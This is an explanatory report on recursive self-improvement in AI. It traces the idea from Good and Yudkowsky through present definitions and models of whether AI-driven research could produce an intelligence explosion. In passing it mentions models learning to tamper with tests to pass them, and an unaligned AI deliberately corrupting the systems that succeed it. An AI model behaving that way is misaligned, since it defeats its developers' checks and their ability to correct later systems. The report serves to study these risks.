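# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: Its Link to an Intelligence Explosion and the Case for Small Experiments Only

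## Where the idea of self-improving AI came from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a more capable one, which then contributes more to the next. People may still do much of the work, but in full RSI, AI proposes, carries out, tests and adopts the improvements with little or no human direction. An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration that takes AI far beyond human ability in a short time, and RSI is the usual explanation of how one could happen. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. From the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed the version in which an AI improves itself. The machines they imagined differ in some important ways from the ones that companies now build.

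### How a present-day AI model is made

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by at each step. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand.

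Developers design a network and collect data, mostly text and computer code. Training then sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and a program measures the error, calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and considerable skill in programming and reasoning. In a later stage, the model produces whole answers, and the training software reinforces the ones that score well. The scores come from people, other models, or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. All of this uses compute, the computing power that developers need to train models, run them and test ideas. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for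 weeks or months.

Researchers test ideas on small models before committing to a run of that size. Somebody proposes a change, perhaps a cleaner mix of data or a different way of connecting the network's layers, and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. Many ideas fail at this stage, and others help a small model but do nothing for a large one. The changes that pass go into the next large run. The developers then test the finished model's abilities, check it for dangerous behaviour, and release it, usually with its weights fixed, so it does not normally rewrite itself during use.

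An AI system that "improves itself" today therefore seldom does so literally. Instead, it does some of the work of building a successor, by writing training code, proposing or running experiments, producing data, or grading answers. Any improvement that has to go into the weights requires more training, which takes compute and time.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it work through a series of steps towards a goal. This software, which programmers often call a scaffold, passes the goal to the model, carries out whatever command the model produces (open a file, run a program, search the web), adds the result to the model's next input and repeats the process. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a training program faster. The model's first output might be a command to read the code, its second an edit and its third a timed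 run. If the program runs slower, the agent can undo the edit and try another. A scaffold may also store notes from one session to the next, run several copies of the model at once, or block certain commands. The scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent can edit it. Because a better scaffold can improve a model's performance without changing its weights, researchers can study self-improvement cheaply by working on the scaffold.

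Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training reinforces whatever scores well, and unintended behaviour can score well too. A model rewarded when its program passes tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Developers also cannot simply read a model's aims from its weights. Self-improvement makes the problem worse in one respect, because an AI system that builds its successor may pass on its own flaws just as people are checking less of the work.

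### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, first set out his argument in talks in 1962 and 1963. The printed version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), is mostly about how a brain or a machine might physically store memories and meanings. It discusses the intelligence explosion in a few sentences near the beginning. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided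 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That condition is an early statement of the alignment problem, and Good did not develop it. His attitude to the prospect was mixed. The paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few pages later, he uses an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and values the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He adds that this value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

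Good also addressed two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, which is about as close as the paper comes to literal self-improvement. B. V. Bowden raised the other objection on British television, saying there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. He guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

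Some of I. J. Good's engineering guesses have aged well. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement as a child does, and to be good with ordinary language, partly so that it could learn quickly from its instructor and later teach the instructor. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, and that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about whether his argument for an intelligence explosion is sound.

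Good's argument is very short. He assumes a machine that already exceeds every human at every intellectual task, and asks what would happen next. He does not discuss how much better each new machine would be than the last or how long each would take to build, though whether the result would be an "explosion" depends on both.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky started from an earlier point, with a machine still much less intelligent than a person, which he called a "seed AI". The term dates from at least 1998, though it is sometimes dated to the 2000s. *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long design document that he announced on a mailing list, had a section on seed AIs and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. The following year, when another subscriber discussed the term, Yudkowsky replied that he had invented it and defined a seed AI as an AI that understands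 its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: seed AI*). The subscriber had asked what "understand" meant for a program, and Yudkowsky answered with a link to a section of his design document.

The name of the process took longer to settle. The 1998 text uses "self-enhancement", while Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, mostly uses "recursive self-enhancement". By then he regarded it as the default route to superintelligence, meaning AI far above the human level. He expected a single seed AI to improve so fast that it would end up with almost unlimited physical power. The book is therefore mainly about how to make such a system benevolent, or "Friendly", and keep it that way while it redesigns itself. Much of this would now be called alignment.

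The book also makes an argument about caution that does not depend on Yudkowsky's forecast being right. Someone estimating a toll bridge's revenue is conservative if he assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge is conservative if she assumes ten times the expected traffic. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, a forecaster might cautiously assume that AI would take months or years to pass from roughly human ability to well beyond it, but a designer of safeguards should plan for weeks or hours. He also thought the fast version the most likely, so his forecast and his planning assumption were much the same. By the same argument, a reader who doubts the fast version would forecast a slower transition but still design safeguards for the fast one.

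*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest early account of how a seed AI would work. By then the definition included the modern term, with a seed AI being one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky compared it with biological evolution, which he described as design and testing without intelligence. Evolution cannot make several changes at once that are harmful separately but helpful together, and it never goes back to reorganise an old design, while programmers routinely do both. An AI that helped build itself could use whatever intelligence it had to add more.

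Yudkowsky saw a chicken-and-egg problem in having an AI help build itself, since a weak AI would be of little help. He therefore expected a young system to improve only small parts of itself at first, judged by clear performance measures that its programmers supplied. True recursive self-improvement would come only once the system had substantial general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design. The first stage fairly describes many current experiments, although the systems in them are language models, which look nothing like the architecture he had in mind. Their abilities come mostly from weights learned in training, and reading the network's source code would explain very little about those abilities.

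Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the idea comes from a late-2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was slang for a very rapid takeoff. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites the procedures by which it thinks. He argued that people have been inventing better tools and methods for thousands of years, but with brains that stayed much the same.

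Yudkowsky explained the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth depends on how much has already accumulated. The equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the rate of return, and its solution is the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). After twenty years, the interest on a $100 bond comes to $200 in the first case and about $573 in the second. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why past trends might be a poor guide once the output of a process becomes part of its input. He did not believe that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

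Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky gave examples where self-improvement had stopped. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, may be able to optimise itself, but it does so once, becomes perhaps 50% faster, and has nothing further to gain. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving process should either level off or accelerate sharply, since steady progress at a human pace would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength. Once people had improved an AI enough for its own improvements to lead to further ones, the result would be what Good had called an intelligence explosion.

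Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that history already contained cases of one kind of growth opening the way to others, and that the conclusion depended on which case one took as the model. His preferred example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users and rarely from one isolated group. This is a real problem for the idea that a single AI could race ahead alone. It is a weaker objection when a company runs thousands of AI agents and also draws on everyone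 else's research, a case neither man was discussing.

### From philosophy to company plans

For years the idea stayed mainly within a small circle of researchers and writers. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on the risk from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Academic work followed, including Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of self-improving software and its possible limits. By 2023 a milder version of the idea had wide support among machine-learning researchers. In a survey from that year, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, according to the Future of Life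 Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* The survey defined this as AI automating most research and development and making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, which is a claim about the speed of technology and not directly about AI far beyond human ability. By September 2026 recursive self-improvement had become part of companies' plans. That month Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its model Claude leads, and OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", while several heads of AI companies joined a public call to slow the technology down. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, noted that the leading companies defined the term differently and quoted two academics who disagreed about how new this was. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed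 out that researchers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought the companies were coming close to full autonomy and called the project probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Self-improvement and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other, though the two ideas have been linked for so long that people often treat them as one. EURISKO improved itself without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky no longer rests his case on the feedback loop of self-improvement. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion site to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls rapid self-improvement decently likely but unnecessary to the book's argument, which requires only that AI keeps getting better until it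 surpasses people, quickly or slowly.

The other question is practical. If self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion, and nobody yet knows how to keep a system aligned while it helps build its successors, should people confine such work to small experiments until they can make it safe? These experiments would tightly limit the compute, the ability and freedom of the AI doing the improving, the number of rounds of improvement, and what anyone does with the result.

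## What counts as recursive self-improvement

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected definitions from more than two dozen works, starting with Good's 1965 paper, and found that most of the terms never spread beyond the work that introduced them. "Recursive self-improvement" did spread, but writers use it to mean different things.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University who has studied the mathematics of intelligence explosions, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" most broadly. He counts any process in which AI helps build better AI, which can then help again, whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system. His definition applies whether progress explodes, speeds up by some multiple, or soon fizzles out.

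In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which is roughly full RSI, at one end of that range. They write that Anthropic is not there yet. Clark used the term more loosely in his newsletter that month, which Cunningham quotes. There he set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' own productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

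The difference has already caused confusion in the press. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda that mentioned early signs of AI speeding up AI research. The agenda used the term "AI-driven AI R&D" for AI's part in developing its successors, and included the question of what measurements might give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting on the agenda, described the speedup itself as recursive self-improvement, which is correct by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's. That summer, Der Spiegel (2026) described recursive self-improvement as still to come.

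A third use of the term derives from Yudkowsky and concerns what improves more than who does the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, defines RSI as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. Yampolskiy describes it as getting better at getting better. By this standard, a system could raise its test scores every week for a year without any RSI if it ended the year no better at finding improvements than when it started.

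Some versions of this third definition go further and build in the result. Yampolskiy writes that a true RSI system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, so that its improvements became more substantial over time. The LessWrong entry has each step yielding exponentially more improvement than the last. I think this is a mistake, or at least

 an unhelpful choice, because it settles the main question in advance. If only an accelerating process counts as RSI, then RSI leads to an intelligence explosion almost by definition, and all the uncertainty moves to whether any real system will ever qualify. Ord leaves the outcome open. He can therefore hold, as he did in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, that RSI probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion.

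Defining RSI by the loop alone, regardless of its results, is safer. Each case still raises four questions: what the AI changes, who chooses and approves the change, whether the gain makes the next improvement easier, and whether the process repeats. Most disagreements about whether something is RSI come from answering one of these questions and assuming the answers to the others.

### What the AI changes

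In this report, the improver is the AI system that makes the improvements, and the successor is the system that results, either a changed version of the improver or a new model.

A system that improves itself may change very little. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts current systems by the layer they alter. Some rewrite the prompt, the text instructions that a model receives with its task. Others build up a memory of notes and reusable tools, adjust the model's weights, or rewrite the scaffold's code. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) also includes changes to hardware and to the system's goals. The time these changes take varies widely, from seconds for editing a prompt to weeks for training a large model and years for developing a new generation of chips.

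The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) uses a similar list with some additions. The lowest item is the output, a single answer that the model criticises and revises. Nothing carries over to the next task, so the system itself is no better afterwards. The next items are lasting changes to the model or to the scaffold, which the survey calls the harness. A system can also change its environment, for example by writing harder practice problems for itself. The last item is the mechanism that produces all the other changes. The survey uses the term recursive self-improvement only when this mechanism changes and the new version goes on to produce later changes.

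*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, instead divides recursive self-improvement into three mechanisms and compares each with a way human abilities have grown.

The route that Genewein and colleagues call genetic works through code and designs. For example, an AI might produce a better training algorithm, network design or chip for the next generation. They think this route could matter much more for AI than it has for humans, because an AI can have quick and detailed access to its own code, while people cannot easily edit their own genes.

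The memetic mechanism works through data, as human culture does through books and tools. A model uses compute to produce a proof, a program or a worked solution, and a later model reads it or trains on it instead of repeating the work. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way, learning from games it played against itself while its design stayed fixed. A rule that stopped AI systems from editing their own code would not prevent this kind of improvement.

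Cooperation is the third mechanism. When agents specialise, they use fewer resources for the same work, and the group can use the savings to add agents and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food. They are unsure how much this matters for AI. Today's "specialists" are often copies of one general model with different prompts, and the gains come mostly from running many copies at once.

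### Who chooses and who approves

Liu and colleagues classify improvement by its target and by the source of its feedback. The feedback may come from people who judge the results, from a direct signal in the environment (such as a program crashing or passing its tests), or from another AI model that grades them. In the most automated case, the system also revises how it grades, based on what it learned in earlier rounds.

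Feedback is different from permission, though. An agent can get all its feedback from automatic tests while a person decides which of its edits to keep. People can also grade every answer while software installs the highest-scoring edits without their approval. Permission is probably more important for safety, because a person who has to approve a change can also refuse it. That protection weakens if the AI produces changes faster than people can read them.

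Another question is who decides what to work on. Anthropic compares Claude to an employee gaining experience. A junior engineer gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could often handle the first two kinds of work but was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

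Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham also quotes, measures autonomy by asking what would happen if either the people or the AI systems were removed. In AI research, her first milestone, "adequacy", is reached when AI systems could just barely keep the research going without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people.

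Cotra's milestones show that autonomy and speed can occur without each other. Anthropic's definition requires only something like adequacy, so it would include an AI that spent ten years designing a slightly better successor entirely alone, but exclude a laboratory in which people and AI together made ten years of progress in one. The laboratory would be much more of a concern to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

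### Whether one improvement helps with the next

Liu and colleagues write a round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here k is the round number, X is whatever the system is changing, Φ (phi) is the feedback, and I is the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them, picks some and applies them. Liu and colleagues call this mechanism the improver, a broader use of the word, since parts of the mechanism may be ordinary code or fixed rules that people wrote. If X is a scaffold and I stays the same in every round, the scaffold may keep getting better, but the process of improving it does not. Under their definition of RSI, X includes I, and the revised I runs the next round.

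Test scores alone cannot show that recursive self-improvement has happened. An agent might become much better at fixing bugs in other people's software without getting better at redesigning agents. Liu and colleagues cite work in which an agent's current score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be.

They recommend letting the original mechanism and the revised one each try to improve the same starting system, on the same budget, to see which improves it more. They describe two such comparisons. The revised mechanism won in the one using a system called MetaRSI-v1, while the one using a system called AIDE² was too close to call. Few claims of recursive self-improvement come with a test like this.

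Yampolskiy does not count gains from added hardware as self-improvement. Almost any program performs better with more memory or faster processors, but buying them does not make it better at improving itself. He argues that the system would have to design a faster kind of memory for the gain to count. This distinction is harder to apply to present-day AI, because a system with twice the compute can run more experiments, and may therefore find more improvements, without being any more intelligent. It still seems right to record hardware gains separately, because otherwise a company could buy more chips and report the result as self-improvement.

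The process also has to repeat. Yampolskiy treats a system capable of one fundamental improvement as the trivial case, and leaves open whether the number of improvements has an upper limit. Rounds vary greatly in length. An agent can edit its scaffold and test the result within hours, whereas a loop that requires training a new model may, as Ord notes, take months or years per round. A hundred rounds of scaffold edits could easily matter less than two rounds of training a new model.

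### Four hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where they disagree, or where people expect them to.

| Case | AI contributes to better AI, which contributes again | The system gets better at improving | AI designs its successor on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Only if a compiler counts as AI | Usually no, at best slightly | No |
| A model that rewrites its own instructions, with fixed weights | Yes, if the new instructions help with further improvement | Only if it rewrites the way it makes improvements | No |
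| A model that writes most of its developer's code | Yes, if the code helps to build better models | The share of code does not settle it | No |
| An AI that trains an unrelated smaller model | Only if the result helps to build later systems | Only if the improver learns or gains something reusable | No |

**A compiler that compiles itself** was one of Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement that soon stops. Ord's definition allows both programs that improve their own files and gains that soon stop, so it excludes the compiler only because a compiler is not an AI system.

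A compiler normally fails the getting-better-at-improving test too, because the faster version applies the same optimisations as before, only sooner. Yudkowsky noticed an exception during the 2008 debate. Suppose the compiler never has time to search through all the optimisations available to it. A version that is 20% faster gets through 20% more of the search in the same time. On simple assumptions, the total speed-up then rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and levels off at 25%, because each round adds only a fifth of what the previous one added. This compiler does improve its ability to improve, but all the rounds after the first add only five percentage points. LessWrong's entry is therefore wrong to treat exponential gains as a consequence of that ability.

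**A model that rewrites its own instructions.** An agent that keeps making mistakes with units of measurement might add "check the units" to its permanent instructions. It would then be a slightly better agent with the same weights. Even in Ord's broad sense, this is RSI only if the better agent goes on to make further improvements. Liu and colleagues would consider it only a change to the harness. They would take a different view if the agent rewrote the instructions that tell it how to revise instructions, and then used the new ones. Promptbreeder, a system they describe, does something close to this by evolving its task prompts together with the prompts that alter them. Fixed weights therefore do not rule out recursion, although they probably limit how far it can go. Anthropic's definition excludes both versions, because neither agent has designed and developed a new model.

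Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Yampolskiy distinguished self-modification from "weak self-improvement" and used "recursive" only for the strongest of his three levels. Zhang and colleagues, applying the same scheme to language models, call the middle level "weak RSI" and put virtually all current systems in it. A reader could therefore think that Yampolskiy's scheme counts nearly every current system as recursive, although none of them qualify under his own wording.

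By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Ord would count this as RSI if some of that code helps build better models, which then help more. Genewein and colleagues largely agree, writing that weak, non-autonomous loops are arguably already at work. Anthropic doesn't count it, because people still set the direction. Yampolskiy calls improvement by mixed teams of humans and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, but doubted that "self-improvement" was the right word while the human scientists in the team stayed as they were.

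The 80% figure is not enough to tell whether the system is getting better at improving. It counts code for a billing page the same as code for a training run, and even writing the training code might never have been a bottleneck. More useful evidence would show that the next Claude arrived sooner, or was better, because the previous one had helped.

**An AI that trains an unrelated smaller model.** Researchers often test AI systems this way because it costs little. Anthropic, for example, gives each new Claude some code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Ord's definition covers an AI that builds an entirely new system, but he has in mind a chain in which each system can do more AI research than the last. If the small model is only used to sort customers' emails, the chain ends there. The work would become part of a loop if a training method that the AI discovered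 were used to train its successor. Until then, the test is not an instance of RSI, though it usefully measures an ability that RSI would need.

### What the "self" is

None of these definitions requires the successor to be the same AI as the improver, which makes the word "self" rather odd. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks, mostly for practical reasons, what exactly "self" refers to. Every automated loop needs a source for the signal that stands in for human judgement. AI agents in a group are usually copies of one trained model, so Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same ideas if they work only from each other's output. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own speaker. He argues that where people draw the boundary of the system affects what they think it can do.

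Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the process of improvement acts on itself, and would be equally happy with "recursive auto-improvement". Yampolskiy noted that if each generation replaces most of its source code, it is hard to say what has survived to be improved. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid this problem, but that term suits language models badly because most of their abilities are in the weights.

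The structural answer is good enough for asking how fast AI might improve, because a loop can accelerate just as well through a series of unrelated models as through successive versions of one model. It does not really answer Salvaggio, because a structure still needs a boundary. AlphaZero improved itself if the boundary includes the rules of chess, which determine who has won. If the boundary includes only the neural network, the most important signal came from outside. Similarly, Claude on its own depends on people to choose its goals, but Anthropic, including both its people and its models, builds tools and uses them to build better ones, as Engelbart's team hoped to do. Anyone who claims that a system improves itself ought to say what the system includes and what it still receives from outside.

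Whether the improved AI is the same as the one that improved it also matters for safety. An online forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from "hard RSI", in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps exactly the same memories and goals. If the original AI were aligned, people would very much want its goals to carry over, but easy RSI doesn't guarantee that they will. If its goals were bad, the danger would be that they did carry over. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

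## When self-improvement would become an intelligence explosion

A system can keep improving itself forever without becoming much more capable. Self-improvement becomes an intelligence explosion only if each round adds enough to the next and the rounds don't keep getting longer.

### The argument in steps

Good's reasoning fits into five steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
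2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That better machine is also a better designer, so it can repeat the step.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 follows if the first machine is about the best that people could have designed, since a better designer could then produce something better. The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. The series can also become slower and slower, if every machine takes twice as long to design as the one before.

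The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. By "soon after" he meant within decades, which is slower than most people would call an explosion. Each premise also assumed that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine, would prevent the step.

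Chalmers started from a machine only as intelligent as a person, so he needed a reason to expect a more intelligent one to follow. He thought people would probably build AI by a method they could extend, for example by improving a learning algorithm, and that the extended method would give AI+. To get from AI+ to AI++, he relied on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers recognised that this thesis was the most promising target for critics. Perhaps a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, and then to 2.5%. The gains would continue indefinitely but add up to only about 21%.

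A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how much depends on this. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two such researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas are gone. If it takes six papers, and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If it takes only three, and each later doubling needs 50% more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months.

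AI does all the research in both cases, and each doubling enlarges its workforce. The cases differ only in how quickly the work gets harder. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that each gain in ability increases research output by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next gain.

### A growth model

Economists already had a model for this kind of problem. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why economies need more and more researchers to keep technology advancing at a steady rate, and several groups have since applied it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of compute yields. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. The model says that A increases at the rate

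dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research effort and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The power λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress; if it is lower, some of their work is duplication. The power β (beta) is greater than 0 and describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

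growth rate = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of compute C. Research effort is then C · A, because more efficient software means more AI labour from the same chips. Putting that in place of R gives

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually compare the two with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the threshold for accelerating growth is r = 1.

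Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is 0.5 and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doubling times are 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on, and their sum converges on 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
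|---|---|---|---|
| β, with λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| Efficiency after three years | about 64 times the start | 8 times | 4 times |
| Long run | infinite at about 41 months | steady exponential growth | slower and slower growth |

The 41-month figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because I chose the starting pace and the value of λ for the arithmetic. It also counts only from the point when AI does all the research. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 2, the total would be about 75 months. In this model, r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ and the starting pace.

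The value of r also could not stay at 2 indefinitely. After twenty doublings, the software would be about a million times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would have to take less than nine hours. Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve reaches infinity a finite-time singularity. The model must have stopped describing actual software progress by then, whether because the software was approaching a limit or because nobody could test changes that fast.

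The model also describes a growing supply of AI labour, which is not quite the same as growing intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points to an error in the other direction. If only total research effort matters, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and I agree. More copies of a mediocre researcher help with work that divides into small pieces, but they may never have the idea that a better researcher would have.

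### What the estimates of r show

Nobody can yet measure r for research done entirely by AI, so researchers estimate it from human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Forethought gave particular weight to an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which counted the researchers in the field and tracked how much compute a program needed to reach a given accuracy. The central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Forethought got 4 by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.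 Forethought warned readers not to rely on that figure.

These measurements mostly miss improvements that developers add after the main training, and they miss new abilities. Forethought thought accounting for each might raise r by up to a factor of two, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. However, the researchers in the historical data had more compute every year, and some of their progress may have depended on it, so Forethought cut its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which only the software improves. All of these adjustments are estimates rather than measurements, and the last one matters a great deal because the range now extends below the threshold of 1 instead of starting there.

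Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07. The paper mainly uses the cost of running AI models, where the earlier studies mostly used the cost of training them, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company could afford. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the two almost cancel. Tadepalli compares the result with earlier estimates, including these:

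| What the estimate is based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include values below 1. The largest disagreement is about how fast efficiency is growing. One of the four studies that Tadepalli pools retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions. It found that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 depended on models also getting larger, and that the gains that worked at any size came to only about 9% a year. Using that figure alone, r would be roughly 0.1, while using only the study of running costs would give about 1.4. Because these inputs differ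 so much, I would not put much weight on the pooled value being just above 1.

Small differences in r can still have large consequences. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and the uncertainty substantial.

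### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

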